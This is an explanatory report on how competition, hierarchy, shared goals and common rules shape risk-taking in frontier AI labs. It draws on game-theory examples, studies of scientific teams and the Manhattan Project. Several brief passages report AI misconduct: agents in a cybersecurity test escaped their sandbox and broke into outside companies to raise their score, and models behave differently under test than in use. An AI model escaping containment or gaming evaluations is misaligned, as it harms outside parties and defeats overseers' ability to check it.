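# How shared goals and chains of command affect risk-taking in AI development

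## Two kinds of risk and four ways to coordinate research

Artificial intelligence (AI) development is the design, training and testing of computer systems that do intellectual tasks. A few companies do most of this work at the leading edge, and their managers decide how quickly to proceed and which dangers to accept. Governments set some limits, investors and customers provide the money, and competition creates much of the pressure to move quickly. People disagree about whether this arrangement leads to too much risk-taking, and about whether a shared goal or a chain of command would lead to better decisions than competition does. Other sciences have used both. The US Army ran the atomic bomb project by command, and molecular biologists in the 1970s agreed among themselves to stop certain experiments.

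A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. In December 2026 the main ones are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), followed by Meta and xAI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists these companies and the chipmaker Nvidia as the signatories of a White House accord on AI safety in September. People now disagree about how fast the labs should move because AI does much of the work of building AI. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic was adding to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. At Google, the share of new code generated by AI and reviewed by people has risen from 25 percent in October 2024 to 75 percent, by the company's figures in The Decoder's *Google says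 75 percent of its new code is now written*. AI does a smaller but growing part of the research. Anthropic tested its models on 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and an AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion in 64 percent of them. Where the researcher had chosen well, models won only about 20 percent of the time. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calls this loop, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The worry is that AI will advance faster than people can check it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no lab can responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

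### Research risk and hazard

This report distinguishes two kinds of risk. Research risk is the chance that a project fails to produce the result its funders paid for. Hazard is the chance that the work or its success harms people, including people outside the project.

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 carried a lot of the first kind of risk and little of the second. The company asked a team of AI agents to work on an open problem in safety research, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. That would have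 disappointed anyone who had funded the project to get a working method for those models, but it would not have hurt anyone.

In July 2026 OpenAI had the opposite problem, which arose because its models worked. During a cybersecurity test, its agents escaped their locked environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies to score higher, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

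A research result can itself be dangerous, even when every experiment is contained. According to *OA联手，挡得住AI这只“灰犀牛”吗？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced on December 5, 2026 that their unreleased models had found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings were a mathematical success, but the two companies restricted access to them, reported them to the US government, and moved up the replacement of their own cryptographic systems from some years away to the first half of 2027.

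An institution can lower one of the two risks while raising the other. Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and is moving more than 100 additional people to safety work. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for part of September and says that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business news report, describes both decisions. Each was meant to lower hazard, but each also raised the chance that the company fails its investors, if they are paying for it to be first. Handing research over to AI has the opposite effect. A lab can run more experiments on the same budget and is less likely to come away with nothing, but Anthropic warns that rare misbehaviour in today's models could compound as those models build their successors.

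The two risks are also linked in safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that extra time helps only if safety research turns it into protection. A short delay adds a lot of protection when that research is productive, but meeting the same limit on danger can take years when it is weak. The benefit of a slowdown therefore depends partly on work that might fail, and the research risk of a safety project becomes a hazard for everyone else.

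### Four ways to coordinate research

Research requires decisions about money, people, speed and precautions. There are four ways to coordinate these decisions, and they differ in how much anyone has to know.

A shared goal is an aim that several people or organisations accept and use to choose their work. It directs people best, because researchers who hold it will choose employers and problems accordingly without being ordered to. It also directs money when funders hold it. It has less effect on the speed of research. For example, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, says that the world may need to buy time but that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. People must be able to tell which work serves the goal, which is hard when "make AI go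 well" can justify both slowing down and hurrying to get there before someone careless. They must also know that others share the goal, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing the statement.

Under a hierarchy, a few leaders decide what others work on and what dangers they accept. Hierarchy is the only one of the four ways to coordinate research that can direct everything at once, including which team gets computers. The leaders of a lab can move staff, cancel a run or demand evidence before work proceeds. For example, OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. Leaders can also reduce precautions. When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in 2024, he complained that safety had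 "taken a back seat to shiny products", according to Lawfare.

A hierarchy needs subordinates to report honestly, even when their news would stop the leaders' favourite project. In AI, honest reports may still be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models that behave differently under test than in use. A company's chain of command also does not extend beyond the company.

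A common rule is a limit that binds every rival at once, unlike one rival's own restraint. It affects how fast labs move and what precautions they take, but leaves each lab free to choose its people, funders and ideas. It requires a lot of information, since somebody has to measure what the rule limits and rivals have to believe the measurement. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a credible pause must also settle what triggers it, what ends it and who judges. Choosing what to measure is also difficult. Some existing rules count the computing power that goes into training, but Bengio and colleagues observe that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers. David Sacks, a White House adviser, raised a political objection, dismissing one of this year's proposals for limits as regulatory capture, meaning rules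 that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) summarises the dispute.

Competition for rewards, whether profit or scientific credit, requires the least central knowledge, because each rival uses its own information to decide which approach to try. The prize also draws in money, people and effort. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which otherwise argues for limits, says that competition drives progress, gives people a choice and helps to keep power from concentrating. Competition is less good at encouraging precautions. Rivals take them to the extent that customers, courts or their own fear discourage carelessness, and Bengio and colleagues argue that this incentive fades when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and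 Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may release too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or wait too long in order to free-ride on a rival's experiments.

Actual labs mix these ways of coordinating research. A frontier lab is run as a hierarchy, usually has a stated mission, and competes with other labs. Its leaders can order a slowdown at any time, so the question is why they would not want to.

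### The two-lab problem

Suppose two equally placed labs each decide whether to race towards a very powerful AI system or hold back. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post on the game theory of AI, describes this problem, which can be illustrated with numbers. In this example, each lab values winning at 10, losing at −10 and a catastrophe at −90. If neither lab builds the system, both get 0. If one builds it, it may cause a catastrophe for both; otherwise the builder wins. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first, and the risk of catastrophe comes only from the system built first. Lab A's average payoffs are as follows, and Lab B's mirror them.

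| Lab A | Lab B | Payoff to A, 5% chance of catastrophe | Payoff to A, 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 0 | 0 |
| races | holds back | 5 | −10 |
| holds back | races | −14 | −26 |
| races | races | −4.5 | −18 |

At 5 percent, Lab A does better by racing whatever Lab B does. It expects 5 instead of 0 if Lab B holds back, and −4.5 instead of −14 if Lab B races. The same is true for Lab B, so both race and each expects −4.5, when both could have had 0 by holding back. In a collective-action problem like this one, everyone would gain if all held back, but nobody gains by holding back alone. The two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios describes the labs' position.

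When the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, racing against a lab that holds back yields −10, so Lab A prefers to do whatever it expects Lab B to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends on whether the labs trust each other. With these payoffs, the game becomes a stag hunt at 10 percent, because a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If it were only as bad as winning is good, the change would come at 50 percent. Setting the payoff for holding back at zero is generous, since it assumes that nothing is lost by postponing the benefits of AI. According to the post, if losing is less bad than winning is good, both labs may prefer the race when the danger is low enough.

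*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is gloomier: a catastrophe that hits every player alike does not deter any of them, because it enters all their payoffs and cancels out. The last two rows of the table show how this can happen. If Lab B is going to race anyway, Lab A faces the same danger whether it joins in or not, and only the prize is left to decide the matter. But the danger does not cancel in the first two rows, where Lab A's restraint would prevent the catastrophe altogether. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to turn on whether a lab can believe that its rival would stop. (In a model where the race unfolds over time, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) likewise finds that low hazard favours racing and high hazard favours holding back, with either possible in between.)

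The hazard externality is the part of the danger from one actor's speed that falls on others and so does not enter that actor's decision. When Lab A races alone at 5 percent, Lab B's payoff falls by 14. Of that, 9.5 comes from losing the contest, and the other 4.5 is Lab B's share of the danger Lab A created. That 4.5 is only a small part of the externality, because the table leaves out the public. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, quotes an anonymous expert who says that developers stand to gain trillions of dollars, and that if the technology kills everyone, there will be nobody to hold them liable.

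The example so far covers only whether labs race, but they also choose how carefully to do so. In a race to the bottom, each lab takes less care because its rivals might do the same. Suppose both labs skip a round of testing, each fearing that the other will, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 5 to 10 percent. Each lab now expects −9, twice the earlier loss. Yet a lab that dropped out would expect −14, even if its rival then went back to testing properly, so both stay in. With these numbers, quitting becomes the better choice only when the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 15 percent. It is uncertain how closely real labs follow this logic. Bengio and colleagues report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, and that there is little evidence yet on how well such measures hold up.

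At 5 percent, a single hierarchy over both labs would hold back, because their combined payoff is −9 whether one or both race and 0 if neither does. It would still leave the public out of that sum unless someone required it to include them. A common rule would instead remove the option of racing alone. At 5 percent the rule needs enforcement, because each lab would gain by cheating, but at 20 percent it mainly needs a way for each lab to see that the other has stopped.

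A shared goal changes what the labs want. If each lab gives the other's losses a little over a third of the weight it gives its own, racing against a lab that holds back stops being attractive even at 5 percent, and mutual restraint can last. But if only one lab holds the goal, it sees no advantage in stopping, even if it weighs its rival's interests equally with its own, because the rival will build the system anyway.

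## How scientists divide themselves between safe and risky projects

The two labs in the example above choose only whether to race, but researchers also choose which approach to try. If everyone in a field works on the same approach and it fails, the field gets nothing. This research risk would exist even if no experiment could hurt anyone. Philosophers and economists have long argued about whether it is handled better by a director who assigns people to approaches or by researchers who choose for themselves.

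### Polanyi's case against a director

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers must finish quickly. If each helper gets a share of the pieces, few of the pieces in any one share will fit together. If each gets a complete copy, the group will hardly be faster than its best member. The helpers do best when they all work on one puzzle in sight of each other, because each can see what becomes possible whenever another fits a piece. A director who told them where to look would limit the group to the possibilities that one person can see.

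Polanyi argues that scientists adjust to each other's published results much as buyers and sellers adjust to prices, and that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill". His main evidence comes from Britain, where in 1945 the committee that funded universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped write the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent out a circular, which the universities seem to have ignored. But the committee could only advise, so its failure is weak evidence about a director who controls the money and the staff. Polanyi also explicitly excludes industrial and government laboratories from his argument, a group that includes frontier AI labs.

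Polanyi also argues that nobody can steer science towards useful ends because nobody can foresee its uses. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on BBC radio for a technical application of relativity, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. This is an odd example to use in defence of undirected research, since it shows that scientists can also fail to foresee dangers. Polanyi says scientists judge each other's work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality, and he doesn't include harm among these standards. He accepts that a society can stop a branch of research, as the Soviet Union did with genetics, but denies that it can shape one. His argument therefore covers research risk but doesn't address hazard.

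Polanyi's argument has a gap even on research risk. He admits that the demand for plausibility pushes scientists towards conformity, and that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good unorthodox work. He trusts the reward for originality to counteract this, but he doesn't show that it is strong enough.

### Ten scientists and two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, modeled the problem mathematically. He imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. Each chemist reasonably chooses X-rays, and the structure remains unsolved. The group would have done better to hedge by having some of its members build models.

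A numerical example shows how large the loss can be. Ten scientists choose between method A, which has a 70 percent chance of being the right one, and method B, which has a 30 percent chance. Each person working on the right method halves the chance that it fails. Method A therefore succeeds with probability 0.7(1 − 0.5ⁿ) when n people work on it, and method B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ᵐ) when m people do. Because only one method can be right, the community's chance of success is the sum of the two probabilities.

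| On A | On B | Community succeeds | Each A worker wins the credit | Each B worker wins the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.70 | 7.0% | – |
| 9 | 1 | 0.85 | 7.8% | 15.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.92 | 8.7% | 11.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.96 | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.97 | 11.5% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.97 | 13.6% | 5.8% |

If all ten scientists pick the likelier method, A, they succeed with probability 0.70. The tenth person on A adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the first person on B would add 15 points. A well-informed planner would put six people on A and four on B, raising the probability of success to 0.97, very slightly more than an even split would give. Kitcher's general formula for the best number on A is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k, where N is the number of scientists, p₁ and p₂ are the prospects of the two methods, and k measures how quickly a method responds to extra workers.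 In this example, k is about 0.69 and the formula gives 5.6.

Kitcher then replaces the truth-seekers with scientists who only want the prize for the discovery. If a method works, everyone working on it has an equal chance of getting the credit, so a crowded method is less attractive. With all ten on A, each has a 7 percent chance of the prize, and the first to switch to B has 15 percent. A second scientist also gains by switching, as does a third (8.75 percent against 8.72). A fourth would cut their chance from 9.9 to 7.0 percent by switching, so they stay on A. The community settles with seven on A and three on B, and succeeds with probability 0.96. This is almost as high as a good planner could achieve by assigning scientists to methods, and much higher than ten truth-seekers achieve when they ignore each other's choices.

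The usual argument against central direction is that a planner who wrongly dismisses B will send everyone to A, which returns the result to 0.70. But the planner has to be very wrong for this to happen. If B really has a 30 percent chance, a planner who thinks it has a 10 percent chance still gives it three people and gets 0.96. One who thinks it has a 1 percent chance gives it two people and gets 0.92. B gets nobody only if the planner puts its chance below about 0.2 percent.

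The credit-seekers turn out to be more easily misled. If all ten believe that B has a 10 percent chance, the first to switch expects a 5 percent chance of the prize instead of 9 percent. Nobody moves, and the community gets 0.70. With these curves, B attracts no one once the shared estimate falls below about one in six. So competition for credit protects a field from a bad consensus only if some of its members don't share the consensus. A single scientist who privately rates B at 30 percent will try it. The case for leaving scientists alone therefore seems to rest less on their incentives than on their holding more varied opinions than a planner would. (The AI field's concentration on ever larger models raises this worry, because the labs' researchers largely agree about what works.)

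All of this assumes that the first worker on a method achieves the most. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass. Suppose that a method needs four people to reach its full potential, and that on Kitcher's curve one person achieves only 16 percent of it and three achieve 84 percent. If everyone is working on A, a scientist who moves to B alone would see their chance of the prize fall from 7 percent to 4.7 percent, so nobody moves. But if the head of a laboratory moves three people at once, each has an 8.4 percent chance, and the community's chance of success rises from 70 to 95 percent. The head also has to keep them there, because any one of the three could do slightly better by going back to A alone. Kitcher concludes that a certain amount of "local autocracy" makes a scientific community more flexible. This argument supports having several small hierarchies that can disagree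 with each other, but not a single large one.

### The priority rule

Under the priority rule, scientists usually give credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and later finishers get little or nothing, however close behind they were. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) defends this rule as a way of allocating researchers. Society gains little when a second team repeats a discovery, so rewarding that team would draw people into work of little value.

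The difference appears when both methods can succeed. Suppose A works with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, independently, and both take equally long. If every success earned the same credit, B's team could expect 43 percent as much credit as A's. If only the first success counts, B's team often succeeds second and earns nothing, so its expected credit falls to about a third of A's. More people then join A, although B still attracts some. Strevens argues that this division is close to the one that benefits society most.

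The argument depends on the first result being correct. In *Novelty vs. Replicability*, Romero (2017) objects that it often isn't, and that the priority rule gives scientists little reason to find out. Journals award priority after reviewers have read a paper, and reviewers don't repeat the experiments. Romero cites a large psychology project in which only around 39 percent of published findings held up when other researchers repeated the studies. He also cites scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen, who tried to repeat 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research and succeeded with 11 percent. Other scientists had cited the studies that failed this test about as often as those that passed. In these cases, the second team contributes a great deal by repeating the work but can expect hardly any reward. The race to sequence the human genome raised related worries about the quality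 of hurried work.

Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, add that credit depends on how news travels through a community, so the person who gets it may simply be better connected. And if only the first to finish gets credit, a team that reaches the same result later because it took better precautions gets no credit for them. Strevens's argument applies to discoveries where a second success adds little, so it would not cover a dangerous technology whose second version is much safer.

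### Sharing results too quickly

Polanyi's helpers do well because they can all see the whole puzzle, but Zollman (2007) found in a computer simulation that sharing less information can help. The simulated scientists repeatedly chose between methods based on their own results and those of the colleagues they heard from. In some settings, communities whose members heard less from each other were more likely to end up with the right answer, though they took longer to reach it.

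A simplified example shows why. Ten doctors each try a new treatment on one patient. It works 60 percent of the time, against 50 percent for the old one, but nobody knows that yet. A doctor drops the new treatment if fewer than half of the results she knows about are successes. If the doctors share all their results, there is a one in six chance that four or fewer patients recover, in which case all ten doctors abandon the better treatment and nobody collects the evidence that would show it is better. If they share nothing, about four doctors abandon it because their own patient didn't recover, but the chance that all ten do is roughly one in 10,000, so at least one almost certainly continues. The drawback is that the doctors who gave up use the worse treatment until they hear from the others.

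A 2010 extension of the model adds stubbornness as a second way to keep minority approaches in use. Scientists who start with extreme beliefs go on testing an unpopular method after the first bad results. But a community that is both stubborn and poorly informed never reaches agreement, even when the evidence is good. Variety helps when it lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends this idea to teams in general. It lists habit, garbled messages and sparse social networks among the things that delay agreement, and a manager would normally try to get rid of all three.

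This doesn't mean scientists should keep secrets. The benefit of communicating less depends on the details of the model, and later work comparing such models found that cutting communication is poor practical advice. A funder can also get most of the benefit by paying a few people to continue with the unpopular method while everyone shares their results, but the funder must be willing to pay for work that most experts expect to fail.

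### Why rewards can make scientists cautious

The credit-seeking scientists in Kitcher's model care only about their chance of winning a prize. Real scientists also need an income, and repeated failures can end a career. In *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, Weisberg (2013) finds that scientists who are reluctant to take research risks tend to herd onto the same work. In his models, paying them to take risks gives a small but significant improvement.

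*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) explains why encouraging scientists to take risks by paying them a lot more is harder than it sounds. It adapts an economic model of contracts in which the employer can't observe what the worker does. The scientific community sees whether a project produced a discovery, but not how hard the scientist worked or how risky the project was. A failed project may be evidence that the scientist attempted something risky or, equally, that the scientist did very little, as Research Information explains in its summary of the work, *Why do researchers often prefer safe over risky projects?*

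Suppose a scientist's satisfaction is the square root of her pay, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If she works hard, a safe project succeeds 90 percent of the time and a risky one 30 percent. Success on the safe project pays $100, and failure on either pays nothing. The safe project then gives her an average satisfaction of 9. To match that, the risky project, which is a third as likely to succeed, would have to pay $900 for a success, or nine times as much.

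If failure pays 25, the risky project needs a prize of only 400, because failing no longer ruins her. But she can also collect the 25 by doing nothing, which gives her a satisfaction of 5. Working on either project gives her 9.5 minus 6 for the effort, or 3.5, so she stops working. The payment that makes the risk tolerable also removes her reason to work. If the community withdraws the payment to keep people working, they go back to safe projects, even if scientists aren't timid and funders aren't short-sighted.

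The problem is smaller if the employer can tell whether a project failed because it was risky or because the researcher made too little effort. Kellogg Insight's *Is Your Team Playing It Too Safe?* (2024), which reports on a model of companies by the economists Hector Chade and Jeroen Swinkels, recommends rewarding risky projects generously when they succeed and being lenient when they fail. Hierarchy may have an advantage here over the open competition that Polanyi describes. A laboratory head who sees a researcher every week knows more about her effort than a journal editor does, and can therefore forgive more failures.

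Some evidence from real grants points the same way. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared two groups of US biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, supported one group with five-year appointments that left them free to change direction and treated early failure leniently. The other group depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health, the government funder, which set shorter grant cycles, specified the work more closely and was less forgiving at renewal. The economists weighted the comparison so that the groups had similar prior records. The Hughes scientists produced many more highly cited papers and moved into newer topics. They also produced more papers that did poorly, as one would expect if they were taking more research risk.

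This is probably the best evidence that the terms of funding change what scientists attempt. But the charity picks people it expects to be bold, and comparing them with scientists who have similar publication records can't fully correct for that. Its appointments also bring more money and prestige, so the study can't show how much of the difference comes from forgiving failure.

### What the data say about hierarchy

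A chain of command might also affect how adventurous research is. The largest study of this is *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022). The researchers started with authors' reports of who did what on 89,575 papers in four journals. Activities such as conceiving, designing, supervising and writing tended to go together, and the researchers counted anyone who did one of them as a leader. A team's L-ratio is its share of leaders, so a team of six with two leaders has an L-ratio of 0.33. The researchers called teams with a ratio below 0.5 "tall" and those with a higher ratio "flat". They then trained a machine-learning model on the reports to estimate the ratio for another 16.4 million papers. Its estimates correlated at 0.66 with the reported values, so they are useful but far from exact.

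Flatter teams were more likely to write papers that combined unusual topics. Taller teams more often developed existing ideas. For this second result, the companion paper Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Quantifying Hierarchy in Scientific Teams*, defines a development index,

D = (B − F) / (B + F + R),

where F counts the later papers that cite the paper in question but none of its references, B counts those that cite both, and R counts those that cite the references alone. If later authors stop citing the older work, the paper has displaced it and D is low. Tall teams also collected more citations in the first ten years and fewer after twenty. Their leaders published more papers than leaders of flat teams, and their supporting members published fewer, so a senior scientist may gain from a tall team even if science as a whole doesn't.

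Team size could account for some of this pattern, because large teams are usually tall, and Wu, Wang and Evans found in 2019 that large teams tend to develop existing ideas while small teams are more likely to disrupt them. Xu and colleagues therefore controlled for team size and compared the same scientist in different teams, and the pattern remained. This rules out the explanation that inventive people simply prefer flat teams, but the same person may still join a flat team for a speculative idea and a tall one to finish an established programme. In that case the project determines the structure, and reorganising a tall team would not make its work more novel. Xu and colleagues describe the causality as unclear.

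These results are also limited as evidence about risk. They come from published papers, so they leave out projects that failed completely, and novelty is at best a stand-in for the chance of failure. None of these studies of teams and grants records whether the research endangered anyone. A highly novel paper from a flat team could be harmless, or it could describe how to make a pathogen more infectious.

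The results also depend on what counts as hierarchy. *Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2021) measured it by how unequal team members were in career length, using 7.7 million teams in five disciplines. By that measure, flat teams received more citations within two and five years, whereas by the L-ratio, tall teams have the early advantage. *Don't follow the leader* (Kelty, Baten and colleagues, 2023) looked at informal authority in physics. Physicists who often cited or worked with one of 303 "superstars" published more, but their work was less innovative. Papers by the superstars' most frequent citers were about 8 percent more similar to each other than papers by occasional citers. That looks like the herding in Weisberg's models, although people who cite the same superstar may simply work on the same subject.

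*Not Just Large* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared countries using contribution statements from 150,817 papers published between 2006 and 2019. Tall teams produced 45.0 percent of the papers from China, 39.7 percent from South Korea and 36.2 percent from Japan, compared with 19.9 percent from the United States. Differences in team size explain only a small part of the gap. Tall teams are more common in countries where people are more accepting of unequal power, and in countries where the main science agency funds more tall teams. Either factor alone would account for most of the difference between East Asia and elsewhere. The two estimates add up to more than the whole difference, so the factors must overlap, and 15 countries are too few to separate their effects.

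Liu and colleagues define a tall team the same way Xu and colleagues did in 2022, but find that teams became flatter in every country between 2009 and 2016. Xu and colleagues estimate that the share of tall teams rose from 50 percent in 1950 to 70 percent in 2015. The studies cover different periods and journals, but the L-ratios they report also differ. In the newer study, half of all papers outside East Asia have an L-ratio above 0.75, while the older one reports an average of 0.43 for *PLOS ONE*, a journal that both include. The two groups presumably read the contribution statements differently, which should lower confidence in the exact numbers.

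The newer study also notes that the main finding can reverse depending on how leadership is defined. When leadership includes supervising, coordinating and writing as well as having the ideas, flatter teams produce more disruptive work. When it means only conceiving and designing the research, earlier work suggests that flatter teams may produce less. Both could be true if teams benefit from sharing a project's management but not its design. A laboratory acting on this would leave the idea to one or two people and give the rest more say in how the work is run and what the results mean.

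## The Manhattan Project: one goal, one command, several routes

The studies of hierarchy above mostly look at small teams writing papers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944 and had one commander. It is probably the best-known case of a hierarchy accepting a great deal of research risk. Its leaders also had to make decisions about hazards to people far beyond the project.

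An atomic bomb releases energy through fission. A neutron splits a heavy atom, which releases more neutrons, and these split more atoms. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries realised that it might make a weapon possible. Many scientists, some of them refugees from the Nazis, joined the American and British programmes because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first.

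### One command

The shared goal achieved little by itself. Albert Einstein and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd warned President Roosevelt about the bomb in August 1939, but a badly run committee then oversaw the work for three years. In 1941 its head, Lyman Briggs, received a British report on how to build a uranium bomb and filed it away without showing it to the American scientists. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts American spending over those three years at $15 million. In September 1942 the army put General Leslie Groves in charge, and the programme spent more than 100 times as much over the next three years.

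The project cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars, equal to nine days of American war spending. Groves controlled the money, the sites and the industrial contractors. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where factories enriched uranium, took 60 percent of the budget, and Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium, took 20 percent. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs, took 4 percent.

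Groves compartmentalised the project, so people learned only what they needed for their own task. Very few people besides Groves and Oppenheimer could see the whole project. Los Alamos was a partial exception, because its scientists met every week to hear about each other's work. Groves accepted these meetings mainly for morale and "a feeling of common purpose and responsibility", according to Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*. Researchers in the laboratory therefore worked rather like Polanyi's puzzle-solvers, in sight of each other, but a commander had chosen the puzzle. They also had no say in what the bomb was for, a question Roosevelt had reserved for a small political committee. His science adviser, Vannevar Bush, told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy.

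### Several routes to a bomb

The first problem was to get material that would sustain a chain reaction. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so any method of separating the two has to rely on their difference in mass, which is about 1 percent. The alternative was plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium much more easily, but in 1942 scientists knew little else about it.

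By May 1942 there were five candidate methods. Three would enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, pumping the gas through porous barriers (gaseous diffusion), or bending a beam of charged atoms with magnets (electromagnetic separation). The other two were reactor designs for making plutonium. James Conant, who helped to direct the work, told Bush that all five looked equally promising but that unforeseen delays could easily set one of them back by six months or a year. He warned that dropping some of them at that stage might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". This is the reasoning behind parallel paths, the practice of funding several routes to one goal at once because nobody knows which will work.

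Conant was right to distrust the early rankings. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, notes that the rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but by November 1942 the project had cancelled the centrifuge production plant. After the war, small teams built working centrifuges that were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks that the wartime engineers settled too quickly on one basic design and made only small changes to it. If so, the leaders' decision to fund several routes did not stop engineers from committing too early to one design within a route.

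Groves also refused to wait for one stage to finish before starting the next. In October 1942 he asked the project's scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected an error of 25 or 50 percent, but they told him it was a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. By November the project had decided to skip pilot plants and go straight from research to full-scale production.

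Los Alamos pursued three bomb designs but favoured the gun, which fires one piece of bomb material into another so that together they are large enough to explode. A small group worked on implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium crush it, as a backup in case the gun failed with plutonium. An even smaller group studied a fusion bomb, which nobody expected to be ready during the war.

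The gun did fail with plutonium. In April 1944 scientists at Los Alamos received their first samples of plutonium from a reactor, and found that its atoms split on their own five times as often as those in the tiny amounts made earlier in a particle accelerator. The stray neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July repeated measurements had removed any doubt. The gun could still work with enriched uranium, but the project had very little because neither of its big uranium plants was producing enough.

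Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in two weeks, moving most of its people from the gun to implosion. But on July 18 he wrote to Groves that the laboratory should wind down its work on purifying plutonium for the gun in a way that let it resume at any time in the next month, in case the measurements turned out to be wrong.

For uranium enrichment, Oppenheimer suggested thermal diffusion, which the project had rejected earlier. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but the product could feed the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of an experimental Navy plant. By spring 1945 the best arrangement was to send uranium through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation, so that each of the once competing methods was used for the stage it suited best. The implosion bomb exploded in the Trinity test on July 16, 1945. The Americans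 dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

Lenfle argues that economists who cite this case have missed what made the project work. They usually describe parallel paths as a contest in which managers start with a fixed list of options and pick the winner. Groves and Oppenheimer also moved people between routes, added a route late, and combined several. They could combine the uranium routes because every plant produced enriched uranium, though at different levels of enrichment. They couldn't combine uranium with plutonium in this way, so the project had to pursue both to the end.

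### When several routes are worth the money

The economist Richard Nelson used the bomb project as an illustration in his analysis of when to pursue several technical approaches in parallel. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended that the US Air Force do so when the technical advance is large, when it is unclear which design is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

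Scherer goes through a numerical example that Nelson published in 1961. A prototype of a fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4, the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force can build several prototypes and continue with the best, or build one at a time and try again if the first is bad.

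| Strategy | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

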